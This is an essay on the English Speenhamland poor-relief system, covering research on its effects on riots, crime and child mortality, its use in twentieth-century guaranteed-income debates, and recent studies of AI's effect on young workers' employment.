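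Suppose a father of three earns 10s. a week in his village, where the parish pays him 1s. 6d. for his third child, and a mill offers him 11s. If the allowance stops when he leaves, his family loses 6d. a week by moving. If it follows him, the family gains 1s. If he instead has a bread scale that guarantees the family 11s. 6d. in either place, he keeps his protection against illness and unemployment when he moves, but the family's income does not rise.

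## What relief did for riots, machinery, crime and child deaths

Parish relief may also have affected how people reacted when they lost their work. Frederic Eden, who published a survey of the poor in 1797, thought so. He wrote that machines made the country richer but threw industrious people out of work, sometimes with "exceedingly calamitous" results. He wanted relief to soften the harm without holding back the machines. If England held them back, he argued, it would have to admit that the Turks were right to keep out the printing press to protect men who copied books by hand.

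Greif and Iyigun (2012), in *Social Institutions, Violence, and Innovations*, used this idea to help explain why England industrialised first. They argue that relief encouraged new technology by making failure less frightening for people who put time and money into an invention. It also gave displaced workers less reason to attack the invention, so its owner could expect to keep the profit. England spent about 7.5 times as much per head on relief as France in the 1780s, and five times as much as Belgium in the 1820s. They think this generosity helps explain why England's transition to a modern economy was fairly peaceful.

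The argument about inventors is doubtful, because an English patent cost more than £100, several years' pay for a farm labourer. Few people who could afford one would have expected to need poor relief. The argument about displaced workers is more plausible, and the records of riots offer a partial test of it.

### Food riots in 39 counties

Greif and Iyigun used the same relief figures to study both population growth and food riots. They compared each county's relief at the six dates with the number of riots in the years that followed, up to 1830, allowing for differences in population, wealth, dependence on markets and earlier riots. On average, a county had 0.78 food riots a year. Where relief was one standard deviation higher, about 5s. 10d. a head each year, there were about 0.41 fewer riots, or roughly half as many. Relief mainly affected whether a county had any riots in a period. Among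 counties that did, more relief did not noticeably reduce the number.

Greif and Iyigun's measure of relief is imperfect because, for four of the six dates, they used the whole local tax, only part of which went to the poor. Some of it paid for law enforcement, which could also have reduced riots. They adjusted for this spending in some versions of their analysis, but counted it as zero in the many counties that had no figures. On the other hand, parishes often spent more after bad harvests and riots, which would make relief look less effective than it was.

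The effect was strongest before the nineteenth century. It was no longer statistically significant when Greif and Iyigun covered the whole period and allowed for changes common to all counties, but it reappeared when they left out the riots of 1816–30. In those years, counties that had spent more on relief in 1815 had more food riots. Greif and Iyigun suggest that the authorities had stopped using relief to keep order, and that relief was by then increasing the population and so the number of poor people.

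The dating is too loose to show that relief stopped keeping the peace just as the bread scales spread. The period in which more relief went with fewer riots includes 1804–14, when many parishes were supplementing wages. In another version of the calculation, which assumes that the effect changed steadily over time, it disappears only between 1843 and 1865, after the Old Poor Law had ended. Protest also changed after 1815, when bread was cheaper and jobs were scarcer, so a count of food riots misses many of labourers' grievances.

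Food riots are also a poor proxy for resistance to machines. Greif and Iyigun counted 101 significant riots and protests between 1770 and 1806, of which 21 were over food and 13 over new technology. Relief could calm a crowd that could not afford bread, but a few shillings a week might not make up for the loss of a weaver's or thresher's trade.

Greif and Iyigun's results for protests about land and enclosure support this distinction. Counties with more relief had more of these protests. Greif and Iyigun did not expect relief to prevent them because they saw them as less economically motivated than food riots. But a family that lost its grazing to enclosure had permanently lost part of its living, much as a hand spinner had. If relief made people accept economic change, it should have reduced these protests too.

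Greif and Iyigun's 2012 paper also found that counties with more relief produced more patents, and that counties with more food riots produced fewer. Patents show where people were inventing things, but not whether the workers who lost their jobs tolerated the result.

### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

The largest wave of unrest in English history began in August 1830, in the part of the country that relied most heavily on relief. Labourers in Kent started breaking threshing machines, and the movement spread across 45 counties. It was named after "Captain Swing", the invented signature on threatening letters to farmers. By 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents, including arson, looting and attacks on officials. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. The army suppressed the rising, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which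 the government commuted.

Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, but early models were expensive and broke down. Farmers adopted them faster after 1810. A horse-driven machine let each worker thresh about five times as much grain as with a flail, and a water-driven one about ten times as much. Before the machines spread, threshing had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income.

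Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, measured how much threshing machines had contributed to the riots. Nobody had recorded where the machines were, so they searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that offered a farm with a threshing machine for sale or rent, or in which manufacturers listed their customers. They added the machines mentioned in the Board of Agriculture's county surveys and matched all these machines with the riots in 9,674 parishes.

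Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 per cent of the others. Each additional machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more incidents, a large difference when the average parish had 0.31. Unemployment also rose more between summer and winter in places with machines. The paper gives winter unemployment as 7.6 per cent in those places and 5.5 per cent elsewhere, but these figures probably measure the rise from summer, because its summary table puts the average winter rate at 12.8 per cent.

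These comparisons could mislead. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying a machine, which would make the effect of machines on riots look smaller than it was. Some other feature of a parish might also have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as an instrument for the number of machines. Wheat was the only crop that early machines could thresh at a profit, and English farmers preferred to grow it on light soils because heavy clay held water and was hard to work. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines and about half as many riots as parishes with no heavy soil.

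There is fairly good evidence that soil affected riots only through the machines. Heavy soil was unrelated to unrest before 1830, to the share of land under grain and to the share of people working on farms. It was also unrelated to relief spending per head in 1803, in the 1,251 parishes with figures. Caprettini and Voth could not control for discontent with the poor laws, but the lack of a link between soil and relief spending makes it unlikely that differences in relief explain their result.

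The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The estimate based on soil is that each extra machine caused 6.4 to 6.6 more incidents. For the roughly 600 recorded machines, that would mean more than 3,800 incidents, but there were only about 3,000 in all. This is probably because the records missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had appeared in the advertisements used to count the machines. If the same was true elsewhere, there were about nine real machines for each recorded one, and each real machine caused about 0.7 incidents, which is still a large effect.

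Displaced threshers seem to have rioted less where they could find other work. Caprettini and Voth found that the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to any of 15 manufacturing centres as in the more distant half. The link was also stronger in districts that had enclosed more land. Both findings are only suggestive, because the soil method was too weak to use on these smaller groups. Distance from the manufacturing centres could also reflect other differences, such as how close many southern parishes were to the first riots in Kent.

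### Why high relief did not prevent the riots

The riots were most common in Kent, Sussex, Wiltshire, Berkshire, Hampshire and Norfolk. Melander and Miotto (2023), in *Welfare Cuts and Crime*, note that the counties where riots occurred had high relief spending. This does not show that relief provoked the riots, because parishes spent most where winter work was scarcest, which is also where threshing machines did most harm. There might have been more riots without relief, but generous spending clearly did not persuade labourers to accept the machines.

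Relief may even have made the machines more attractive to farmers, since it made winter layoffs cheaper. If five equal farmers together paid 80 per cent of the poor rate, one who replaced a thresher on 10s. a week with a machine would save £8 in wages over sixteen weeks. If the parish then gave the man 5s. a week, the farmer would pay only about 13s. towards his relief, and the man's winter income would fall by half. Caprettini and Voth did not test whether farmers in parishes with generous relief bought more machines.

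Relief had also become less generous in some places, as the later Cambridge scales show. A man of fifty in 1830 could remember when relief was more generous and when threshing lasted all winter.

Labourers' demands concerned wages and their treatment by the parish, as well as machines. Hammond and Hammond describe an agreement at Brede in Sussex in November 1830, under which a married man with two children would get 2s. 3d. a day over the winter and 2s. 6d. from March, plus 1s. 6d. a week for a third child. The labourers also insisted on removing the assistant overseer. They put him in a cart he had made paupers pull and wheeled him out of the parish. In Hampshire, crowds attacked the workhouses at Selborne and Headley.

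At 2s. 3d. a day, a Brede labourer with three children would have had 15s. for a full week, including the allowance. The Stradbroke scale guaranteed a family of that size 12s. 3d. whether the father worked or not. The Brede men wanted higher pay plus a fixed sum for children, so they would have kept everything they earned. One village's terms can't be generalised to 45 counties, but they show that labourers could want a child allowance and still hate the officer who ran parish relief.

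### What the 1834 Act cut

The uneven cuts that Clark and Page used to study rents also allow a test of how relief affected crime and health. The cuts fell far short of what the royal commission had intended. According to the Peel Web, the industrial poor law unions of Lancashire and Yorkshire never enforced the workhouse test and kept supplementing incomes. According to Victorian Web, the Poor Law Commissioners allowed outdoor relief as early as 1837 at Nottingham, where the new union had started during high unemployment. Many northern unions had no suitable workhouse, and Bolton's guardians did not receive an order to build one until 1854.

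The 1844 order against outdoor relief applied to 477 unions, but 81 of these were also under the looser order of 1842. Higginbotham, in *Outdoor Relief*, notes that this gave them some discretion. Another 32 unions, mostly in the industrial north, were under the 1842 order alone. This order required men to work for relief, usually by breaking stones or picking old rope apart, and at least half of the relief had to be in food, clothing or other goods.

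Historians disagree about how far unions followed the orders. According to Boyer, Michael Rose and Anne Digby argue that both rural and urban unions largely evaded them. Karel Williams points to the falling number of able-bodied men on relief and the new workhouses, and concludes that outdoor relief for such men had ended by 1850. Lynn Lees studied three London parishes and six provincial towns around 1850 and found that most of the working-age men who received help still got it at home. Both accounts may be right about different places. In a thesis on Lancashire, Darwen (2016) stresses how much practice still varied between unions.

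Spending nevertheless fell quickly, and most of the fall came before the 1844 order. Researchers can therefore study the effects of the cuts by comparing how much spending fell in different places, whatever the official rules were. A union that evaded the rules counts as one with a smaller cut. This comparison measures the effect of a partial reduction in relief, so it cannot show what a complete ban would have done. It also misses some of the loss to families. Unions spent part of the remaining money on workhouses and officials, so payments to people at home probably fell by more than total spending.

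### Crime after the cuts

Melander and Miotto studied 52 counties of England and Wales from 1820 to 1842. They took relief spending and criminal charges from annual tables prepared for Parliament. They also copied more than 250,000 individual charges, with the type of crime, from court records for 1828–40.

A simple comparison of spending and crime could mislead, since a county might change its relief and the rest of its budget at the same time. Melander and Miotto therefore relied on how strongly the Act affected each county. For every extra £1 per head that a county had spent before 1834, its spending fell by an extra 10s. afterwards. High-spending counties tended to be rural and close to London, so they allowed for people's occupations and for distance from London in each year. Before 1834, crime had followed similar trends in high- and low-spending counties, which makes the comparison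 more convincing.

The table shows the estimated effect of cutting relief by £1 a head. Average spending was only £0.47 a head, so the last column gives the effect of a more typical cut of 4s. (£0.20).

| Type of charge | Average per 1,000 people | Change for a £1 cut | Change for a 4s. cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crimes | 1.14 | Rise of 1.11 | Rise of 0.22 |
| Non-violent property crime, such as theft and poaching | 0.96 | Rise of 1.11 | Rise of 0.22 |
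| Violent property crime, such as robbery | 0.10 | None | None |
| Crimes against people | 0.09 | Rise of 0.07 | Rise of 0.01 |
| Malicious damage, such as arson | 0.04 | Fall of 0.22 | Fall of 0.04 |

In a county of 200,000 people, a 4s. cut would have added about 44 charges a year to the usual 227. Melander and Miotto estimate that the Act caused about 2,700 extra non-violent property crimes a year across England and Wales, 17.2 per cent above the previous level. The fall in malicious damage reflects the many prosecutions for machine-breaking in high-spending counties in 1830 and 1831, and it disappears when Melander and Miotto leave out those years.

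The pattern suggests that people stole to replace lost relief. Thefts by servants, who rarely received it, did not increase. The effect on non-violent property crime was also stronger in the colder months when wages were unusually low or food unusually expensive.

Melander and Miotto read too much into the seasonal difference in charges. A £1 cut added 1.33 charges per thousand people between October and April, but only 0.70 between May and September. They see this as evidence that labourers without winter work were responsible for the increase. But the colder period was two months longer and normally had about two and a half times as many charges, so the proportional rise was somewhat larger in summer.

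The crime figures count charges rather than offences, because nobody kept national records of offences before 1857. The figures would also rise if farmers became more willing to prosecute people for poaching or stealing wood. Melander and Miotto checked that new police forces and changes in sentencing did not explain their result, but they could not observe how willing victims were to prosecute. The estimate for all crimes depends on the adjustments for occupation and distance from London. Without these, a £1 cut adds 0.63 charges per thousand people instead of 1.11. Both figures support the conclusion that cutting relief increased theft, though the larger one may overstate the increase.

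The effect began to fade after about five years. Melander and Miotto suggest this happened because relief recovered slightly and courts had imprisoned or transported many offenders. A slump in the industrial towns in 1841 and 1842 may also have contributed by raising crime in counties where the Act had cut relief least.

### Child deaths after the cuts

The effect on young children was more serious. In *The new poor law and the health of the population of England and Wales*, Green, Mesevage, Mooney and Szreter estimated how rural death rates responded to relief spending, then applied the result to the cuts that followed the Act. They conclude that deaths at ages 1 to 4 rose by 8 to 10 per cent and that rural life expectancy at birth fell by 2 to 4 per cent. If life expectancy had been 45 years, that would be a loss of roughly one to two years.

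The study covers more than 7,700 rural parishes and combines mortality records with historical questionnaires, according to King's College London's *New study links 19th Century poor law to rising child mortality* (2025). It identifies the loss of allowances for larger families as a key cause of the rise in child deaths, especially in counties that had used the Speenhamland system. It makes sense to look for this effect in children of this age because most had stopped breastfeeding and depended on the household's food, and poor nutrition made them more vulnerable to infection.

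The main difficulty is separating the effect of the cuts from other reasons some districts were unhealthier than others. Official registration of deaths began only in July 1837, after spending had fallen sharply, so a simple before-and-after comparison is hard. The result is more convincing because deaths rose in the age group and the kind of county where losing family allowances should have done the most harm. A bad harvest or an epidemic would not obviously have followed the same pattern.

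Szreter, Mooney and colleagues give larger figures in *The tragedy of the repeated history in Britain of austerity causing mortality*, which also criticises recent British benefit cuts. They report that in 307 poor law unions containing the most rural 30 per cent of the population, relief fell by 47 per cent between 1834 and 1838 and deaths among children under 10 rose by 12.5 per cent. The 12.5 per cent figure covers a wider age range than the 8 to 10 per cent, so the two need not conflict.

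Their estimate of 19,000 extra child deaths a year in these unions is much harder to accept. If that was a 12.5 per cent rise, these districts would previously have had about 152,000 child deaths a year, yet only about 350,000 people of all ages died each year in England and Wales around 1840. The 19,000 may be a total for several years. The percentages are a better guide to the scale of the harm.

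These deaths are relevant to the dispute about who gained from allowances. Clark and Page estimated that farmers replaced about three-quarters of the lost relief with higher pay. A large rise in child deaths would be surprising if every family had recovered most of what it lost. But farmers who raised wages had no reason to pay fathers more than bachelors, so families with children may have recovered a smaller share.

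Suppose a parish has ten labourers, and four of them, all with large families, each lose an allowance of 2s. a week. If farmers return three-quarters of the 8s. by raising everyone's pay equally, each man gets about 7d. more. The six men without allowances keep the whole gain, while the four fathers, who have the most children to feed, are each about 1s. 5d. worse off.

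## How Speenhamland entered debates on guaranteed income

People who argued about guaranteed incomes in the twentieth century mostly knew Speenhamland from *The Great Transformation* (1944), by the Hungarian economic historian Karl Polanyi. He argued that the allowances were meant to protect villagers but ended up ruining them. Opponents of income guarantees later used his account, though Polanyi favoured protecting workers from the market.

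### Polanyi's explanation

Polanyi's interest in Speenhamland began in Vienna. In the years after the First World War, the city's socialist council built large blocks of cheap housing, while tenants in other housing paid a small fraction of their old rents and public money sustained unemployment benefits. According to Block and Somers, the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek argued that such help would harm the people it was meant for, as Speenhamland had. Almost all the historians Polanyi could consult agreed that Speenhamland had degraded the poor. He therefore accepted that it had failed and tried to explain why Vienna's policies had not.

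In 1795 Parliament loosened the settlement laws, so labourers could more easily leave for better-paid work in towns. Polanyi thought the squires wanted to keep their workers without matching town wages, and that allowances let them do so. In his account, once the parish guaranteed a family's income, a labourer gained nothing by pleasing his employer, and a farmer could find men at almost any wage. The men then worked badly, which gave farmers another reason not to pay them more.

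If the parish made up any wage, however low, pay should have fallen to nothing. Polanyi argued that it didn't because most country people would put up with almost any hardship to avoid becoming paupers. They kept working for low wages without claiming relief, and their employers profited without having to pay higher parish rates.

The last step in Polanyi's argument concerned trade unions, which Parliament banned in 1799 and 1800. He thought that if labourers had been free to organise, relief for the unemployed would have helped them hold out for better pay, and allowances might have raised wages. He believed that strong unions in Vienna, supported by unemployment benefit, had stopped wages from falling too far.

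This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Vienna, as Polanyi noted, did not supplement wages, so it cannot show what unions would have done under a bread scale. In England, southern farm workers' real wages rose in the years after Parliament lifted the ban on unions in 1824, but cheaper food is a likelier explanation than unions, which few of these workers had even then. In 1834 a Dorset court sentenced six farm labourers to transportation over an oath they had sworn in forming a union.

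Polanyi also opposed a return to the principles of 1834, and called the New Poor Law perhaps the most ruthless social reform in modern history. In his view it created a national labour market, and people then needed unions and factory laws to protect them from it. He distinguished support for the unemployed from wage supplements for people in work. The Mond Plan, a British proposal of 1926, would have used the unemployment fund to top up industrial wages, and he complained that the public still could not see the difference.

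In one of his notes, Polanyi suggested that Edward Wilson, a canon of Windsor and a Berkshire magistrate, might have written the Speenhamland scale. Wilson published a pamphlet whose substance, he said, someone had suggested at the meeting of 6 May 1795. He wrote that labour "had in all ages found its level, without the interference of law", and proposed parish relief that would bring a couple with one child up to 5s. a week, a shilling less than the magistrates allowed. If Wilson did write the scale, at least one of the men behind it saw relief as a way to leave wages alone, which may help explain why the magistrates chose relief over a minimum wage.

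### What Polanyi got wrong

In 1943, G. D. H. Cole warned that Polanyi had presented Speenhamland as far too universal and had made "much too light of county differences in wage policy". By then Polanyi had already sent the manuscript to his American publisher. The printed book describes the scale as "the law of the land over most of the countryside" and treats the years from 1795 to 1834 as one continuous regime. This account is hard to reconcile with Neuman's sixteen Berkshire parishes, none of which used the scale.

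Polanyi noticed that the cost of relief was bearable. He reported that southern England spent a little under 3.3 per cent of its income on the poor rate, and that total spending fell after 1818. He concluded that the real damage was to labour productivity. But he had no independent measure of productivity, and later estimates of wheat output and farm employment make a collapse very unlikely. His claim that employers benefited from allowances has held up better. Boyer, and Clark and Page, also think that relief replaced some wages, though they explain it differently and, unlike Polanyi, do not conclude that it made labourers poorer.

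### The memo of 1969

President Richard Nixon took office in January 1969 wanting to replace Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the main US welfare programme for poor families. The Nixon Library's *Welfare Reform* (2023) credits the replacement, the Family Assistance Plan, largely to Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a sociologist who advised Nixon on urban affairs. The plan would have given a family of four with no other income $1,600 a year, plus $800 in food stamps. Many of the people it would have added to the rolls had jobs, so it was reasonable to ask again whether public money would depress wages.

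The plan drew on the negative income tax, which the economist Milton Friedman proposed in 1962. Friedman wanted recipients to keep at least half of what they earned, whereas under a bread scale, a family earning less than the guaranteed income lost as much in relief as it gained in earnings.

In mid-April 1969 Martin Anderson, an economist on the staff of Nixon's adviser Arthur Burns, wrote "A Short History of a 'Family Security System'", a paper consisting mostly of extracts from Polanyi. According to Block and Somers, Anderson argued that a floor under poor families' incomes had in practice become a ceiling on their earnings. He feared that Moynihan's plan would do the same. Robin (2013), in *When Richard Nixon Met Karl Polanyi*, observes that few readers have noticed Polanyi's caveat about the ban on unions, though he grants that Polanyi mentions it only in passing. Without this caveat,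 Polanyi's socialist argument for organised labour becomes an argument against income guarantees.

Nixon asked Moynihan to find out whether Polanyi was right, and Moynihan's staff reviewed the historical writing of the time. Blaug had published both his articles by 1964, so a serious answer to Polanyi was already in print. Block and Somers, who take the episode from Moynihan's 1973 book, do not report what the staff concluded.

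*The bizarre tale of President Nixon and his basic income bill*, a popular retelling in The Correspondent, gives far more influence to the memo, which it says "completely changed Nixon's mind" and altered the course of history. According to the article, Nixon's advisers reassured him with early results from income trials in Seattle and Denver, but those trials had not yet begun. The article also dates the memo to the day Nixon had meant to announce the plan. He may have had an April date in mind, but according to the Nixon Foundation he presented the plan to the country on 8 August, almost four months after the memo. The plan still included the $1,600.

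The memo may have affected the plan's conditions. Before announcing the plan, Nixon added a rule requiring recipients without jobs to register with the Department of Labor. The Correspondent attributes the rule partly to worries about Speenhamland and partly to the need to win over Republicans. Nixon told his staff that he did not "care a damn about the work requirement" and called it the price of getting the $1,600. If he meant this, Polanyi had not persuaded him that the payments would ruin recipients.

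### Why the plan failed

The House of Representatives passed the bill in April 1970 by 243 votes to 155, as Alberti and Brown (2013) recount in *The rise and fall of guaranteed income*. The Senate Finance Committee then blocked it. Some Republicans thought it too expensive, while some Democrats wanted larger payments. The House approved a revised version the following year by 288 to 132, but it also failed in the Senate.

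People could argue for or against a guaranteed income without citing Speenhamland. Coleman (2022), in *Getting Tough or Rolling Back the State*, shows that free-market economists were divided over the idea. Friedman and George Shultz, Nixon's labour secretary, supported a guaranteed income because it would give poor people cash to spend as they chose and remove the need for many officials. Burns, Anderson and the journalist Henry Hazlitt opposed it. Hazlitt predicted that people would give up unpleasant jobs and that politicians would keep raising the payment to win votes. He also objected in principle that the plan ignored the difference between people trying to support themselves and people who were not.

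Senior and Chadwick would have recognized some of these objections, but Hazlitt could make them without knowing anything about English parishes. Polanyi's pages reached Nixon and led his staff to check the history, but there is no good evidence that the pages changed any votes in the Senate. Block and Somers write only that the plan was defeated after Nixon discussed Polanyi, which is true but leaves the reader to assume a connection.

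### From Nixon to the welfare law of 1996

Anderson used the story again in *Welfare* (1978), quoting Polanyi at length against both AFDC and income guarantees. The historian Gertrude Himmelfarb set out the old criticisms of Speenhamland in *The Idea of Poverty* (1984), and later compared the system's supposed effects directly with those of American welfare. Charles Murray argued in *Losing Ground* (1984) that welfare had weakened poor people's work habits and sexual restraint. In 1996 Congress passed the Personal Responsibility and Work Opportunity Reconciliation Act, which ended poor families' entitlement to federal assistance.

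Block and Somers say that Congress passed this law "in the shadow of Speenhamland". They show that several influential critics knew the English precedent and repeated its arguments. They also accept that Speenhamland seldom came up openly in politics, so its influence on members of Congress was at most indirect. The critics of AFDC also drew on a different part of the Speenhamland story than Anderson had in 1969, when he worried that employers would pay less. They complained that AFDC, which went mainly to single mothers, discouraged work and marriage, an argument that came from Malthus more than from Polanyi.

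The wage argument returned in Canada in December 2000, when the prime minister, Jean Chrétien, suggested a guaranteed annual income. The *National Post* wrote that Speenhamland had let employers pay less than a living wage and landlords raise rents, and that some workers had been better off on benefits. Some American writers on the left also feared that a minimum income would become a maximum.

### Why the story lasted

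By 2003 historians had been rebutting the 1834 case for forty years, with little effect on politics. Block and Somers give two reasons. First, Malthus claimed to have found a law of human behaviour, like Newton's law of gravity, rather than arguing from evidence about particular parishes, so facts about how labourers had lived seemed irrelevant. Second, his story was complete by 1798, only three years after the magistrates met, and later writers could apply it to any group of poor people.

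Their other reason is that the historians who rejected the story had no single account to replace it, which seems right. "Relief ruined the poor" is easy to remember, while the research suggests that relief for people able to work partly replaced wages, that other relief supported the old, the sick and children, and that the balance between the two varied from parish to parish.

The comparison with Newton explains less about Polanyi and Anderson, who both appealed to the historical record. Polanyi mistakenly trusted a record that looked solid in 1944. The story also survives because it is partly correct. A payment that falls by a shilling for every shilling earned weakens the reason to work, which is clear without any evidence from England.

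Block and Somers overcorrect when they conclude that a floor under incomes "certainly did not" become a ceiling in these years. Clark and Page's later estimate suggests that higher pay made up for much of the relief that parishes cut after 1834. The relief they cut was probably the part most closely tied to work. The estimate is imprecise, but it raises too much doubt to justify "certainly".

Their argument about modern schemes is stronger. Most proposed income guarantees do not require people to work, whereas a Berkshire labourer who walked out of a job had to convince the magistrates that he was still "industrious". If an employer cut wages to take advantage of a modern guarantee, workers could leave and live on the payment while they looked for a better job, so employers would be more cautious about cutting pay. The guarantee would give each worker some of the bargaining power that Polanyi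 expected from unions, provided the payment was large enough to live on for a while.

### Basic income and automation

The debate turned to automation in 2017, when the British Labour Party was showing interest in both automation and a universal basic income. Some writers on the left hoped that the two together would free people from paid work. Pitts, Lombardozzi and Warner (2017) disagreed in *Speenhamland, automation and the basic income*. They described the Speenhamland payments as a prototype basic income for people whom machines had put out of work. They argued that the payments, by keeping these people at subsistence level, had preserved a miserable way of life "in aspic", and that a basic income could likewise preserve an economy of low-paid, unrewarding jobs.

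Their main example, the handloom weavers who lost their trade to power looms, is a poor fit. Few power looms existed in 1795, and the Berkshire magistrates were dealing with farm labourers whose wives were losing spinning work. The largest group of weavers lived in Lancashire, which in 1831 spent less than half the national average per head on relief. Parishes there sometimes helped weavers, but such modest spending is unlikely to have kept a whole trade alive. The stocking makers around Nottingham, whose parishes topped up their low wages, would have been a better example, though it would still have to be shown that the men would otherwise have left for better jobs.

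The evidence on migration also counts against the idea that relief kept people from moving. Boyer found that the loss from labourers staying in the countryside was small, and Clark and Page found that cutting relief hardly changed parish populations. Some parishes sent money to parishioners in the mill towns, which helped them move. Pitts and colleagues make a stronger case when they argue that workers' power decides who benefits from new technology, and that plans for a basic income need to take conflict between workers and employers more seriously. Polanyi had made a similar argument about allowances.

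In *Speenhamland, automation, and Basic Income*, a reply in the same journal, *Renewal*, the basic income advocate Malcolm Torry denied that Speenhamland had been a basic income. He called the parish supplement a dynamic subsidy because it was means-tested and rose when wages fell. A basic income would be a static subsidy because it would stay the same whatever a person earned. If bread cost 1s. a loaf and a farmer cut the wage of a father of three from 8s. a week to 6s., the Speenhamland scale would have kept the family's income at 9s. With a flat payment of 1s., its income would have fallen from 9s. to 7s., giving the father a strong reason to resist the cut. Torry therefore expected collective bargaining and the legal minimum wage to matter more under a basic income.

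Torry is right about the bread scale. But many parishes paid a fixed sum for the third or fourth child whatever the father earned, which was a static subsidy in his sense. So "Speenhamland", as older writers used the word, covered both kinds of payment he contrasts. A fixed payment could still change wages if enough people worked more or less because of it.

Rodriguez describes a similar division in the French debate. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs wants an unconditional income that people can add to by working, which would also give them a right not to work. Other reformers would pay only people who hold or return to low-paid jobs. Rodriguez sees this approach as a mixture of the Speenhamland wage supplement and the New Poor Law's insistence on work. Its opponents fear that it would create more bad jobs. Speenhamland is a better precedent for their argument than for criticism of a universal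 payment, because both Speenhamland and this approach pay people for being in low-paid work.

### Speenhamland in the AI debate

AI has since given these proposals new supporters. White (2025) notes in *From innovation to inequality* that some of the strongest advocates of a basic income run the companies whose products may destroy jobs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, was involved in OpenResearch, which ran the large American cash trial. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional just got more* that a British minister, Jason Stockwood, called in early 2026 for a basic income to cushion job losses from AI.

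Few people seem to have brought Speenhamland into this newer discussion. One exception is *The Speenhamland Lesson for AI*, an anonymous, undated entry in the You On AI Encyclopedia, on a small website. It argues that the bread scale left labour as something to buy and sell, and so made permanent the dependency it was supposed to relieve. The entry offers this as a warning against a basic income as the response to AI.

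This argument applies Polanyi's 1944 account of Speenhamland to AI. It repeats his claim about dependency, the part of his account that Baugh's figures most clearly contradict, since relief spending in the south-east fell almost as soon as bread became cheaper. It also uses Speenhamland as a warning about basic income, although the scheme reduced a family's payment by everything the family earned. An argument about AI that drew on the later research would have to begin with the women who had worked as spinners, because machines had displaced them and the Berkshire scale deducted any remaining earnings from their families' relief.

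## How displacement by AI compares with the loss of spinning and threshing work

Nobody counted the unemployed when hand spinning disappeared, so historians reconstruct the losses from travellers' reports and a parish questionnaire. Economists who study AI have monthly payroll records, tax registers and household surveys. They still disagree about whether AI has put many people out of work, largely because they study different workers and compare them with different groups.

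### The gap for young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found the clearest sign of lost jobs. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

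Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. The exposed jobs therefore had 19 per cent fewer young workers in 2026 than if they had grown like the rest (89 rather than 110 for every 100 in 2022). The shortfall had grown from 15 per cent in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent.

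Employers created this gap by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them any faster than before. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Kaymak (2026) similarly found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people in those occupations take longer to find new work.

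Job losses were greatest in occupations where people had AI do tasks for them, judging by records of how people used Anthropic's model Claude. Where people mostly used AI to help with their own work, employment held steady or rose, especially for experienced workers. AI would be expected to produce this pattern, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proved that it did.

In the study's own checks, comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halved the gap between the groups most and least exposed to AI, from 18 to 9 percentage points. Part of the gap may reflect something else that hurt young graduates, such as the schooling they lost in the pandemic. But AI may also be best at what people learn from books, in which case the adjustment removes part of its real effect.

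Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020. They had lost this lead by November 2022 and then fell 17 points behind, which suggests that the later decline was not only the end of the boom.

The size of the gap also depends on the source. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was only 2 points and may have been zero, compared with 13 in the payroll records. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial firms. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where young people's exposed jobs grew faster than the others in the survey. A change in how the Census Bureau weighted the survey may explain some of this. The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so 19 per cent is probably too high for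 the country as a whole.

### Studies that found little or no effect

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) had data on which people and firms used AI, which the American researchers lacked. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of each person's pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared. They found that using a chatbot had no effect on pay or hours, and their estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent.

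In Denmark, as in the United States, young people's share of jobs in occupations exposed to AI fell, dropping about 0.6 percentage points in two years from about 8 per cent. But it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. By Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates, those workplaces could explain at most 0.14 points, or roughly a quarter of the decline.

This is good evidence that chatbots had not changed much inside Danish firms by December 2024, when the data end. It is weaker evidence about the hiring of newcomers. An employer who expects AI to do junior work may stop recruiting before buying any software, and then firms with and without chatbots will look alike. Humlum and Vestergaard accept that such hiring freezes may be part of the explanation. They think effects on non-users were small, because 99.5 per cent of non-users said chatbots had not changed their pay. However,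 everyone they surveyed had a job, so the survey did not measure effects on people who had not been hired.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used much newer data from the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official American unemployment rate. They suggest that 2026 may be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for its effect on graduates to show. Recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 was not unusually high compared with earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The result did not change when they included people who said they wanted a job but whom the official rate leaves out.

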